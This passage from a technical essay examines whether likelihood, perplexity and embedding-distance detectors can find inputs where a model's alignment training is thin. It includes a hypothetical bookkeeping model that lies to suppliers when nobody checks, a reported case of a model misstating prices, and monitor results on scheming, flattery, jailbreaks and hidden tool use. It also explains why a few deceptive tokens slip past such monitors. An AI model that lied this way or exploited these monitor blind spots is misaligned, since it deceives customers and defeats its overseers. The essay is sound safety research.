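Bomatter and colleagues propose a different test that needs only one image rather than a batch, because each image gives 3,072 numbers. They run the flow backwards to turn the image into noise. If the image is familiar and the flow is accurate, the resulting numbers should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They use the Anderson–Darling statistic to check whether the numbers have the right bell-shaped distribution. To detect repeating patterns, they divide the standard deviation of the noise's power spectrum by its mean, a ratio that is 1 for pure noise. The detector ranks both results against those of familiar images and uses the more extreme rank.

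For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test had an AUROC of 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. It would also detect the data with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, because those numbers have the wrong distribution even though their squares average 1. It has trouble with plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn them into proper noise even in familiar images.

The paper promises strict control of false positives, but the formal guarantee is loose. With $n$ familiar images for calibration and a chosen false positive rate $\alpha$, the true rate is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

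$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 1%, 5,000 images and 95% confidence, the limit is about 16%. The measured rates were close to the chosen ones, so the method does much better in practice than the proof guarantees, at least while the familiar images stay the same.

### No test covers every departure

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every detector of this kind does no better than chance against some unfamiliar distribution, even if it uses the exact training distribution. A detector reduces each input to a score, and many inputs share the same score. A new distribution can change the relative probabilities of inputs that share a score without changing how often each score occurs.

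One of their examples starts with a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions and moves every point onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The change is obvious in a plot, but each point has the same density under the original Gaussian as before, so neither likelihood nor typicality can detect it. Additional statistics detect some changes of this kind but not others.

The same can happen with prompts. Suppose two requests were equally common in training, and the bookkeeping model answers one honestly and the other with a lie. If a customer sends only the second request, no test based on likelihood will flag it.

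Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which departures from the training data matter before they can call one detector better than another. If a developer can describe the unfamiliar distribution exactly, a detector that uses the likelihood ratio between it and the training distribution catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at any given false positive rate. For the bookkeeping model, the relevant departure might be emails to suppliers in which a lie would be profitable and nobody would check.

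A developer who can describe those emails can also write a few hundred of them and see whether the model lies. That would measure the model's behaviour directly, which none of the typicality experiments did. A detector built for such emails would still help find them among millions of others after release. For situations that nobody thought to describe, the developer has to use a general-purpose test without knowing which departures it misses.

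## Does a language model's own probability show where its alignment training is thin?

A language model's own probability mostly doesn't show where its alignment training is thin, because it depends on all the model's training data, nearly all of which is pretraining data. A model can assign a request high probability because similar text is common on the web, even if alignment training never covered anything like it. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after fine-tuning removes much of this effect, but the comparison is usable only for some kinds of training.

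### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so researchers usually average over the $T$ tokens instead. The result is called perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity.

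A text's probability and perplexity under a language model can change even when the request in it stays the same. Suppose an email asking a supplier to confirm a delivery has ten tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.2. The email then has a probability of about one in ten million and a perplexity of 5. If polite padding doubles its length and is equally predictable, the probability falls to about one in 95 trillion, while the perplexity stays at 5. If one of the original ten tokens is instead a rare supplier name with a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity rises to 13.5. If the original email is repeated so that it appears three times, and the model gives each token in the second and third copies a probability of 0.95, the perplexity falls to 1.8.

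Repetition has made real detectors fail in this way. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on pairs of sentences and used its perplexity to detect altered pairs. The AUROC was 0.196 when the alteration added "and true is true" five times, because the padded text was more predictable than the original. It was 0.045 for pairs in which one sentence nearly copied the other but used an opposite word to contradict it.

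Wording also affects the probabilities that newer models assign. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answers of physics problems, each written in several versions. Where the versions differed by an irrelevant variable, which left the correct answer unchanged, the largest drop in log-probability for each problem averaged 0.515 nats. A drop of that size cuts a probability by about 40%.

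### Familiar text in an unfamiliar situation

The bookkeeping model might receive an email that asks, in fluent English, what its previous supplier charged. This email has low perplexity because the web is full of business correspondence. Whether alignment training ever rewarded the model for answering such a question honestly barely affects its perplexity. Conversely, developers might train a model on thousands of requests in an odd template full of codes and rare names, and a new request in that template could still have higher perplexity than the supplier's email.

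*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how pretraining teaches a model to follow many requests that its safety training never covered. Many of those requests are among the text that pretraining covered best, where the model's perplexity is lowest.

Pretraining coverage and alignment coverage overlap more when developers include alignment data in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares a model trained on written safety reflections only after pretraining with one also trained on them during pretraining. The second model's recognition rate for unsafe responses was more than 10 percentage points higher. The paper's explanation is that reflections in the pretraining corpus appear in a much broader range of contexts. For a model trained this way, familiarity from pretraining would be some evidence of alignment coverage, but perplexity still couldn't distinguish familiar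 topics that came with reflections from those that didn't.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Arora, Huang and He tested how well perplexity detects unfamiliar text in 14 pairs of datasets, and compared it with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data. In 12 pairs, the datasets differed mainly in style or subject, such as film reviews and reviews of local businesses, and perplexity was the better detector in 11 of these. In the other two pairs, the unfamiliar texts belonged to categories missing from training, and the classifier's confidence did better. With five categories of news as the familiar data, perplexity detected articles from other categories with an AUROC of 0.602, compared with 0.789 for the classifier's confidence.

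The hardest case for perplexity was a set of film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their verdict. Perplexity separated the edited reviews from the originals with an AUROC of 0.535, barely better than guessing. This case resembles the problem with values more closely than the others do, because an equally small change can make an honest email dishonest.

The same experiments show how little a detected change of style may matter. A classifier trained on short film reviews correctly classified 93.8% of new film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews, yet perplexity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.987. An alarm based on perplexity would have stopped the classifier on text it classified just as accurately. On another pair, the AUROC was 0.946 and accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. The two detection scores are nearly the same, so they don't indicate which shift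 is harmful.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the perplexity of a model's own output could detect inputs unlike its training data. For a model trained to summarize BBC articles, perplexity detected Reddit stories well, with an AUROC of 0.909. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was only 0.424, because the model's summaries of them tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that was wrong as a summary. In translation, the AUROCs ranged from 0.343 to 0.657.

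Perplexity was somewhat better at predicting quality, but only on familiar material. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for chat dialogues. It was therefore less useful as a warning of poor summaries on unfamiliar inputs, where a developer would most want one.

### Skill is not the same as values

The best evidence that probability predicts behaviour comes from simple puzzles. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded a remark about planning when the letters were shifted by 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when they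 were shifted by 12. Shifts of 13 appear in web text more than 100 times as often as shifts of 12.

GPT-4's accuracy depended less on the probability of the prompt than on the probability of the answer. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. When it put a sentence into cipher, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. A detector that scores only the prompt therefore uses the weaker of the two signals.

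OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning, depended less on familiarity. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost as often as from the first letters, although it used far more reasoning on the second-letter task. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Both models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that rare tasks become less of an obstacle as models improve.

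These results are about competence, and a more competent model may just lie better. The honest answer also isn't always the most probable one. If negotiators on the web often bluff about rival offers, a bluff may be the most probable reply to a familiar email.

Skill and safe behaviour can also generalize differently after similar training. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

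### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If pretraining familiarity is the problem, one can try to subtract it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability of a text under the base model, $p_0$, by its probability under the fine-tuned model, $p_1$:

$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big].$$

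A high score means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more likely, or made it less likely. Words to which both models assign the same probability add nothing to the sum, whether they are rare names or polite padding. The likelihood ratios for images used a background model or a compressor where this score uses the model before fine-tuning.

To see why this could approximate alignment coverage, suppose the base model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and fine-tuning moves it part of the way towards the alignment data, so that $p_1 = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{align}}$. Then

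$$\frac{1}{S(x)} = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{align}}(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.5 for text that never occurs in the alignment data and 50.5 for text that is 100 times as common there as in pretraining. So under these assumptions the score ranks texts by how common they are in alignment training relative to pretraining.

A developer needs to know roughly how many alignment examples there are of a given kind of prompt, and relative coverage doesn't show this. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of each dataset and another makes up a trillionth of each. The ratio is 1 for both kinds, but an alignment dataset of ten million examples would contain about ten of the first and almost certainly none of the second.

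The ratio works well on many ordinary detection tests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on long newsgroup posts and tried to detect short sentences from film reviews. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, because short texts have higher total probability whatever they are about. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. On a harder test with requests to a digital assistant, it raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917.

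The likelihood ratio did worse than raw likelihood at finding spam among text messages, scoring 0.866 to raw likelihood's 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose. Both models assign these misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels out one of the best clues.

The results on questions are more worrying if you want a warning before the model acts. The researchers tried to tell general questions from maths problems using a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. Scoring only the questions gave an AUROC of 0.21 on one set and 0.13 on another, where guessing would give 0.5. Scoring the model's answer given the question raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.75. But with a model fine-tuned for law, the same score had an AUROC of 0.0045 on a set of everyday practical questions. Only scoring the answer by itself beat guessing throughout, and the model has to answer first, which is too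 late if the answer sends an email or makes a payment.

Zhang and colleagues blame the failure on how short and uninformative many questions are. Prompts may also be hard to score because many developers compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict the prompts. Its probabilities for them change only as a side effect, and the derivation above no longer applies.

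Reinforcement learning breaks the derivation completely. A common objective is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The probability of the prompt itself appears nowhere. For each training prompt, the best possible model satisfies

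$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, an honest one with reward 1 and a lie with reward 0, and the starting model gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 1.46 for the honest answer and 0.54 for the lie. At the optimum, these figures are the same whether the prompt appeared once in training or a million times. The ratio now reflects how well training rewarded an answer compared with the alternatives, and if training had rewarded the lie, the lie would have the higher ratio.

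The base model may also be a flawed reference. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three models on 200 harmful requests before instruction training. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. If a base model already behaves as though it had some alignment training, dividing by its probabilities removes part of what the ratio is supposed to measure. This error probably varies a lot between model families.

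### Counting in the training data

If the training data is public, researchers can search it directly instead of using the model's probabilities. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that counts phrases of any length in a trillion tokens. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the list. Finding where they begin takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion tokens, because each comparison halves the part of the list left to search. Finding where they end takes about 40 more, and the distance between the two places in the list is the count.

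*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a model's output. It finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data and ranks the source documents by how well their words match. A developer with access to the alignment data could count matches in pretraining and alignment training separately, which is impossible with a perplexity score. The search is useful for checking whether a test question leaked into training or whether a particular refusal is a stock phrase.

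Exact text matching is much less useful for measuring coverage of situations, because a small change of wording can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used OLMoTrace to look for the sources of computer code after someone had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on fragments of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high it ranked the true source. Renaming the variables left only short pieces of unchanged text, which many unrelated programs share.

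Ordinary language has the same problem. "Please pay the invoice" and "kindly settle this bill" share no phrase, so a search for one will not find training examples that use the other. The sentence "our last supplier charged us less" could also be a lie and still match a hundred honest emails exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 lied in a message when it passed off reduced prices as those of its old distributor. Detecting the lie required a record of earlier purchases, which a search for the message's words would not have found.

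### Tests against safety behaviour

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether perplexity can detect when a model fails to refuse a harmful request. Patterns in the internal activity of two Gemma 2 models did better, with average AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.990. However, the internal patterns had an advantage, because the researchers found them by comparing successful refusals with failed ones, while perplexity uses no examples of failure. Developers have no such examples for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

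A more relevant test leaves the failures out of the training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on a restricted set of chats. They also fine-tuned a language model to predict whole safe conversations from that set, including the prompts, so its perplexity should be a closer measure of alignment coverage than a base model's. They added this perplexity to the guard model's score and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations each monitor flagged, with both models built from Gemma 2 9B.

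| Conversations | Guard model | Guard model and perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe chats like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% |
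| Average of the eight unsafe sets | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| Harmless chats in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% |

Perplexity raised the average by about 4 points but also flagged one in nine harmless Swahili conversations. The gain was 5.4 points with Qwen2.5 32B and only 0.2 with Gemma 2 27B.

Perplexity detected almost none of either kind of dishonesty about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that it works when many tokens are surprising, as in gushing flattery, but that a few surprising tokens barely change the average. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 195 each have a probability of 0.2 and the five that make up the lie each have a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is 5.7, compared with 5 without the lie, and harmless conversations easily differ by more than that. The bookkeeping model would probably lie this way too, with a false figure in an otherwise routine email.

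Even the successes give limited support to the idea of finding thin coverage in advance. In the tests for scheming, flattery and control, the prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts, and only the answers were unusual. Perplexity helped because it detected that the bad answers were unusual. A score computed from the prompt, before the model replied, would have had nothing unusual to detect.

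## How well does distance in embedding space detect unfamiliar inputs?

Distance in embedding space detects a change of subject or style very well but is much less reliable when an unfamiliar input closely resembles the training data. It has one clear advantage over a model's own probability, because developers choose which examples to measure the distance from and can compare a new prompt with the alignment data without including the pretraining data.

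Distances between raw inputs mostly reflect irrelevant details. For example, darkening a photograph of a dog changes every pixel, but the photograph still shows the same dog. Training makes a network's features (the numbers in an embedding) less sensitive to details that don't help with its task. This helps a detector unless one of those details is what makes an input unfamiliar.

### Three measures of distance

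Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took an ordinary trained image classifier and fitted a Gaussian cloud to the features of each class. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features $f(x)$ of each, for instance from the last layer before the classification.
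2. Average the features of each class $c$ to find its centre, $\mu_c$.
3. Compute one covariance matrix for all $N$ images, which describes how widely features spread around their class centres and which of them vary together:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top.$$
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centre and keep the smallest:
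$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half this squared distance. Setting a maximum distance therefore sets a minimum density, which is Bishop's 1994 rule applied to features.

Suppose an invoice has two features, the number of items and the total, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. Invoice A is 2 above average on both. Invoice B is 1 above average in items and 1 below average in total. The Euclidean distance from the centre is 2.83 for A and 1.41 for B, so A looks stranger. For a point $(u, v)$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

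$$\frac{u^2 + v^2 - 2(0.9)uv}{1-0.9^2},$$

which is 4.2 for A and 20 for B. A is just a large order, while B charges very little for its size. Euclidean distance treats every cluster as a sphere, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains, whereas Mahalanobis distance allows for elongated ones.

With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance detected SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. Combining scores from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the AUROC to 0.991. Glow's raw likelihood had scored below 0.1 on the same pair of datasets.

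House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tried a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, and the AUROC was only 0.750. To find out why, they split the distance into separate directions:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

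Here $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the centre along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. The unfamiliar images were farther out than familiar ones only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions made up a large part of the total but did not help distinguish the two sets.

Suppose unfamiliar inputs lie 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and look normal in 2,000 others. The first direction adds about 25 to their squared distance. The others add about 2,000 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 63. The AUROC is therefore only about 0.61, although the first direction alone would separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly.

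The remedy is relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \min_c\, \mathrm{MD}_c(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x).$$

In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The method is again a likelihood ratio with a background model. It raised the AUROC to 0.811 on the CIFAR pair and from 0.531 to 0.690 on DNA from unfamiliar bacteria.

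Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption, because the features they examined failed a statistical test for it. They scale every feature vector to length 1, sort the training examples by their distance from the new input, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}.$$

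This is also an estimate of density. If $k$ of $n$ training examples lie within $r_k$, the density nearby is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^{m-1})$, where $m$ is the number of features. The choice of $k$ determines how many nearby examples an input needs to count as covered. The ImageNet experiments used $k = 1{,}000$, so an input with 500 near-identical training examples can still get a large distance.

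With thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar ImageNet images, Mahalanobis distance missed 87% of unfamiliar ones and nearest-neighbour distance missed 55%. Nearest-neighbour distance worked well only when the feature vectors were scaled. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which put them far from each other, and in a related model the share of missed images was 61 percentage points higher without scaling. Scaling may therefore explain part of nearest-neighbour distance's advantage over Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, report that later work largely fixed Mahalanobis distance's poor performance on ImageNet by normalizing the features. *MahaVar* (2026) describes an improved version, Mahalanobis++, as state of the art and extends it.

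Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule matches the best possible classifier built from the estimated densities. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs that land among the familiar ones.

### Dogs that look like cats to the network

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this omission is a basic flaw in the whole approach. Distance shows whether an input's features are unusual, but this doesn't establish whether the input comes from a different distribution, because a classifier doesn't need to learn features that would reveal the difference.

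A network trained on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 classified these with about 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Fur, for instance, is enough to distinguish a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, but dogs also have fur.

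Li and colleagues tested how common such overlap is in four models trained on ImageNet, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. The classifiers still couldn't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the hard cases, especially ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories that ImageNet lacks.

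Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which seems a little too strong. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, and earlier layers may keep information that the last layer has lost. Lee and colleagues found that features from some lower layers were better than the final features for detecting certain unfamiliar images. Still, the linear classifier gives a generous estimate of how well a detector could do if it used only the last layer's features and never saw unfamiliar examples.

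### Which directions matter?

Even when features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, a distance measure may give too little weight to the directions that distinguish them. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined features of familiar and unfamiliar images, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it achieved nearly all of the improvement possible from better use of the features.

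The best directions differed between unfamiliar datasets. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of photographs of textures and photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but it brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

This weakens the reply that density would predict values if we measured it in the right space. In these experiments, the right space depended on which inputs the researchers wanted to detect, and they could find that space only because they already had examples of those inputs.

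A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a convolutional network, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The fit to familiar images got steadily worse, but the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD images rose at every step. Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance did better than Euclidean distance on smaller images.

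Both results make sense if the useful differences lie in different directions in each case. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, points out that Mahalanobis distance works badly when the useful signal is in the directions where familiar data varies most, because dividing by a large variance shrinks the signal. The 120 useful directions that Ren and colleagues found were these high-variance directions. In the invoice example, Mahalanobis distance plays down large orders, which is a mistake if the developer is worried about them.

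Li and colleagues show the same conflict in one dimension. Familiar data has mean 0 and unfamiliar data mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data is centred at 0, and its density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left of all the data fits the familiar data very badly but gives 0.921, because it ranks the inputs by size. Nobody would choose that model without knowing that the unfamiliar inputs are larger.

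Li and colleagues also found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting plants and animals as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them.

Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. Suppose half the training images show dogs from 1,000 equally common breeds, and half show cats from 10 equally common breeds. If the model tracks breeds, each dog breed counts as 100 times rarer than each cat breed. But a developer looking for other species would consider dogs as familiar as cats. Similarly, alignment data with honest answers on 1,000 narrow topics could look sparse on each topic, even if it covered honesty well overall.

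Adding examples of unfamiliar data to the training set only helps a network detect similar data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often misclassified hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by over 10%. Training a language model to pause on strange inputs could similarly make it hesitate in situations where its values would have held.

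### Moral differences that the features leave out

If two inputs have the same features, every distance computed from those features is the same for both. Suppose a customer asks the bookkeeping model for a copy of her payment history, and later her former husband asks for it, giving his own name. If training never required the model to take account of who was asking, its features might put the two requests at the same point. If the model sent her the history, it would then send it to him too, which would be a serious breach of privacy. A detector using those features would measure both requests as equally close to the training data.

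By contrast, if a model lies only when nobody can check, its features must differ somewhat between the situations where it lies and those where it doesn't, because identical features in the last layer would produce identical outputs. A detector can still miss this difference among thousands of irrelevant directions.

### Do pretrained language models have better features?

The classifier that confused dogs with cats was trained on only three kinds of object. A large language model is trained on novels, court judgments and arguments about ethics, so it probably represents many moral distinctions that its alignment training did not cover. This broader training makes complete overlap in embedding space less likely, and it also gives the model many more features unrelated to the distinction at hand.

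Scale improved detection only slowly in Li and colleagues' experiments. They tested twelve image models, the largest of them a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best ordinary detector did worse. A separate comparison of 54 models used classifiers' confidence instead of distance, and detection was much better for models that had also trained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that larger collection, so these models had already learned from similar ones.

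The most useful study for text is *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), in which Uppaal, Hu and Li measured distances in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning it to classify the familiar texts. The table gives AUROCs, with the familiar set named first.

| Texts | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
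|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Long film reviews, short film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| News, other categories of news | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

Mahalanobis distance between the pretrained model's embeddings detected texts from another source almost perfectly. With newsgroup posts as the familiar set, it scored at least 0.990 against each of the seven other datasets. But it performed close to chance when the unfamiliar texts were news articles from categories missing from the familiar set.

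Plots of the features explain both results. Before fine-tuning, texts from one source form a single cluster, far from texts from other sources, with all the categories of news mixed together inside it. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into a smaller one for each category. Texts from other sources then fall into the gaps between these clusters, closer to familiar data than before, while unfamiliar categories of news become easier to separate. Detection of texts from other sources got worse with more training. With one method of fine-tuning, the AUROC in the first row of the table fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

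*Trust The Typical* (2026) calls this trade-off the "fine-tuning paradox", because fine-tuning a model for a task degrades the geometry that detection depends on. The term fits inputs from a new source better than unfamiliar inputs from the same source as the training data. Ren and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped detect unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. It raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.755 to 0.979 on requests that fit none of a digital assistant's categories. Relative Mahalanobis distance had already reached 0.920 without fine-tuning, so the pretrained features already contained much of the information needed for detection.

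Alignment training doesn't sort texts into categories, so the two patterns may not carry over to it. But the two kinds of shift correspond to different problems for the bookkeeping model. Its new job differs from the training chats much as film reviews differ from newsgroup posts, and a distance computed from pretrained features would probably detect that on the first day. An email that makes a lie profitable differs more subtly from an ordinary supplier email, as one category of news differs from another.

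Recent work has improved detection in hard cases but has not solved them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusted the covariance matrix used in Mahalanobis distance, which raised the method's average AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 on four hard comparisons between image datasets.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best detector depends on the geometry of a network's features, and they could predict a shortlist from measurements on the training data alone. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between always using the strongest single detector and using the best available one. This is evidence that developers can learn something useful without unfamiliar examples. However, a developer would still have to choose from the shortlist and might not pick the best detector. The study also covers only images.

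Balachandran's results support Li and colleagues. Balachandran switched off some of each model's attention heads and measured how its embeddings of images, scanned documents and text changed. In 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could detect the unfamiliar ones from these measurements, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched this classifier, and the new measurements gave no meaningful improvement over Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings. For a Mac hardware newsgroup that Balachandran had removed from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data, the detectors fitted only to familiar data all scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier trained with labels reached 0.88.

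The same paper warns that a low score doesn't always mean distance has failed. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, which looked very poor until Balachandran noticed that the model had trained on memos and that the detector's reference set included them. Retraining without memos raised the score to 0.911. A company could easily make the same mistake if it tests a detector on supposedly new prompts without checking them against its own alignment data.

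Distances between texts can also miss unfamiliar inputs because of averaging. A language model produces a list of features for every token, and a common way to get a single point for the whole text is to average these lists. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that this can make familiar and unfamiliar texts indistinguishable. For example, if a familiar text has two tokens with feature values 1 and −1, and an unfamiliar text has two tokens with value 0, both texts average 0. A false price in a long supplier email would also barely move the average, just as it barely changes perplexity.

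## Are unusual prompts the unsafe ones?

Unsafe prompts often look unusual compared with a collection of harmless ones, but so do harmless prompts of a new kind. A detector trained only on safe data can therefore score very well on a benchmark but do worse than guessing when it meets new kinds of harmless prompts. Adding a small set of labelled examples fixes most of this problem, because the detector can then use information about harm as well as unfamiliarity.

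Such detectors are attractive because nobody can list every harmful request in advance. A developer instead collects examples of acceptable use and flags any input far from them. This is the same method as Bishop's density alarm, but researchers now judge it by whether it catches unsafe inputs, which is harder than catching unfamiliar ones.

### A detector trained on safe prompts alone

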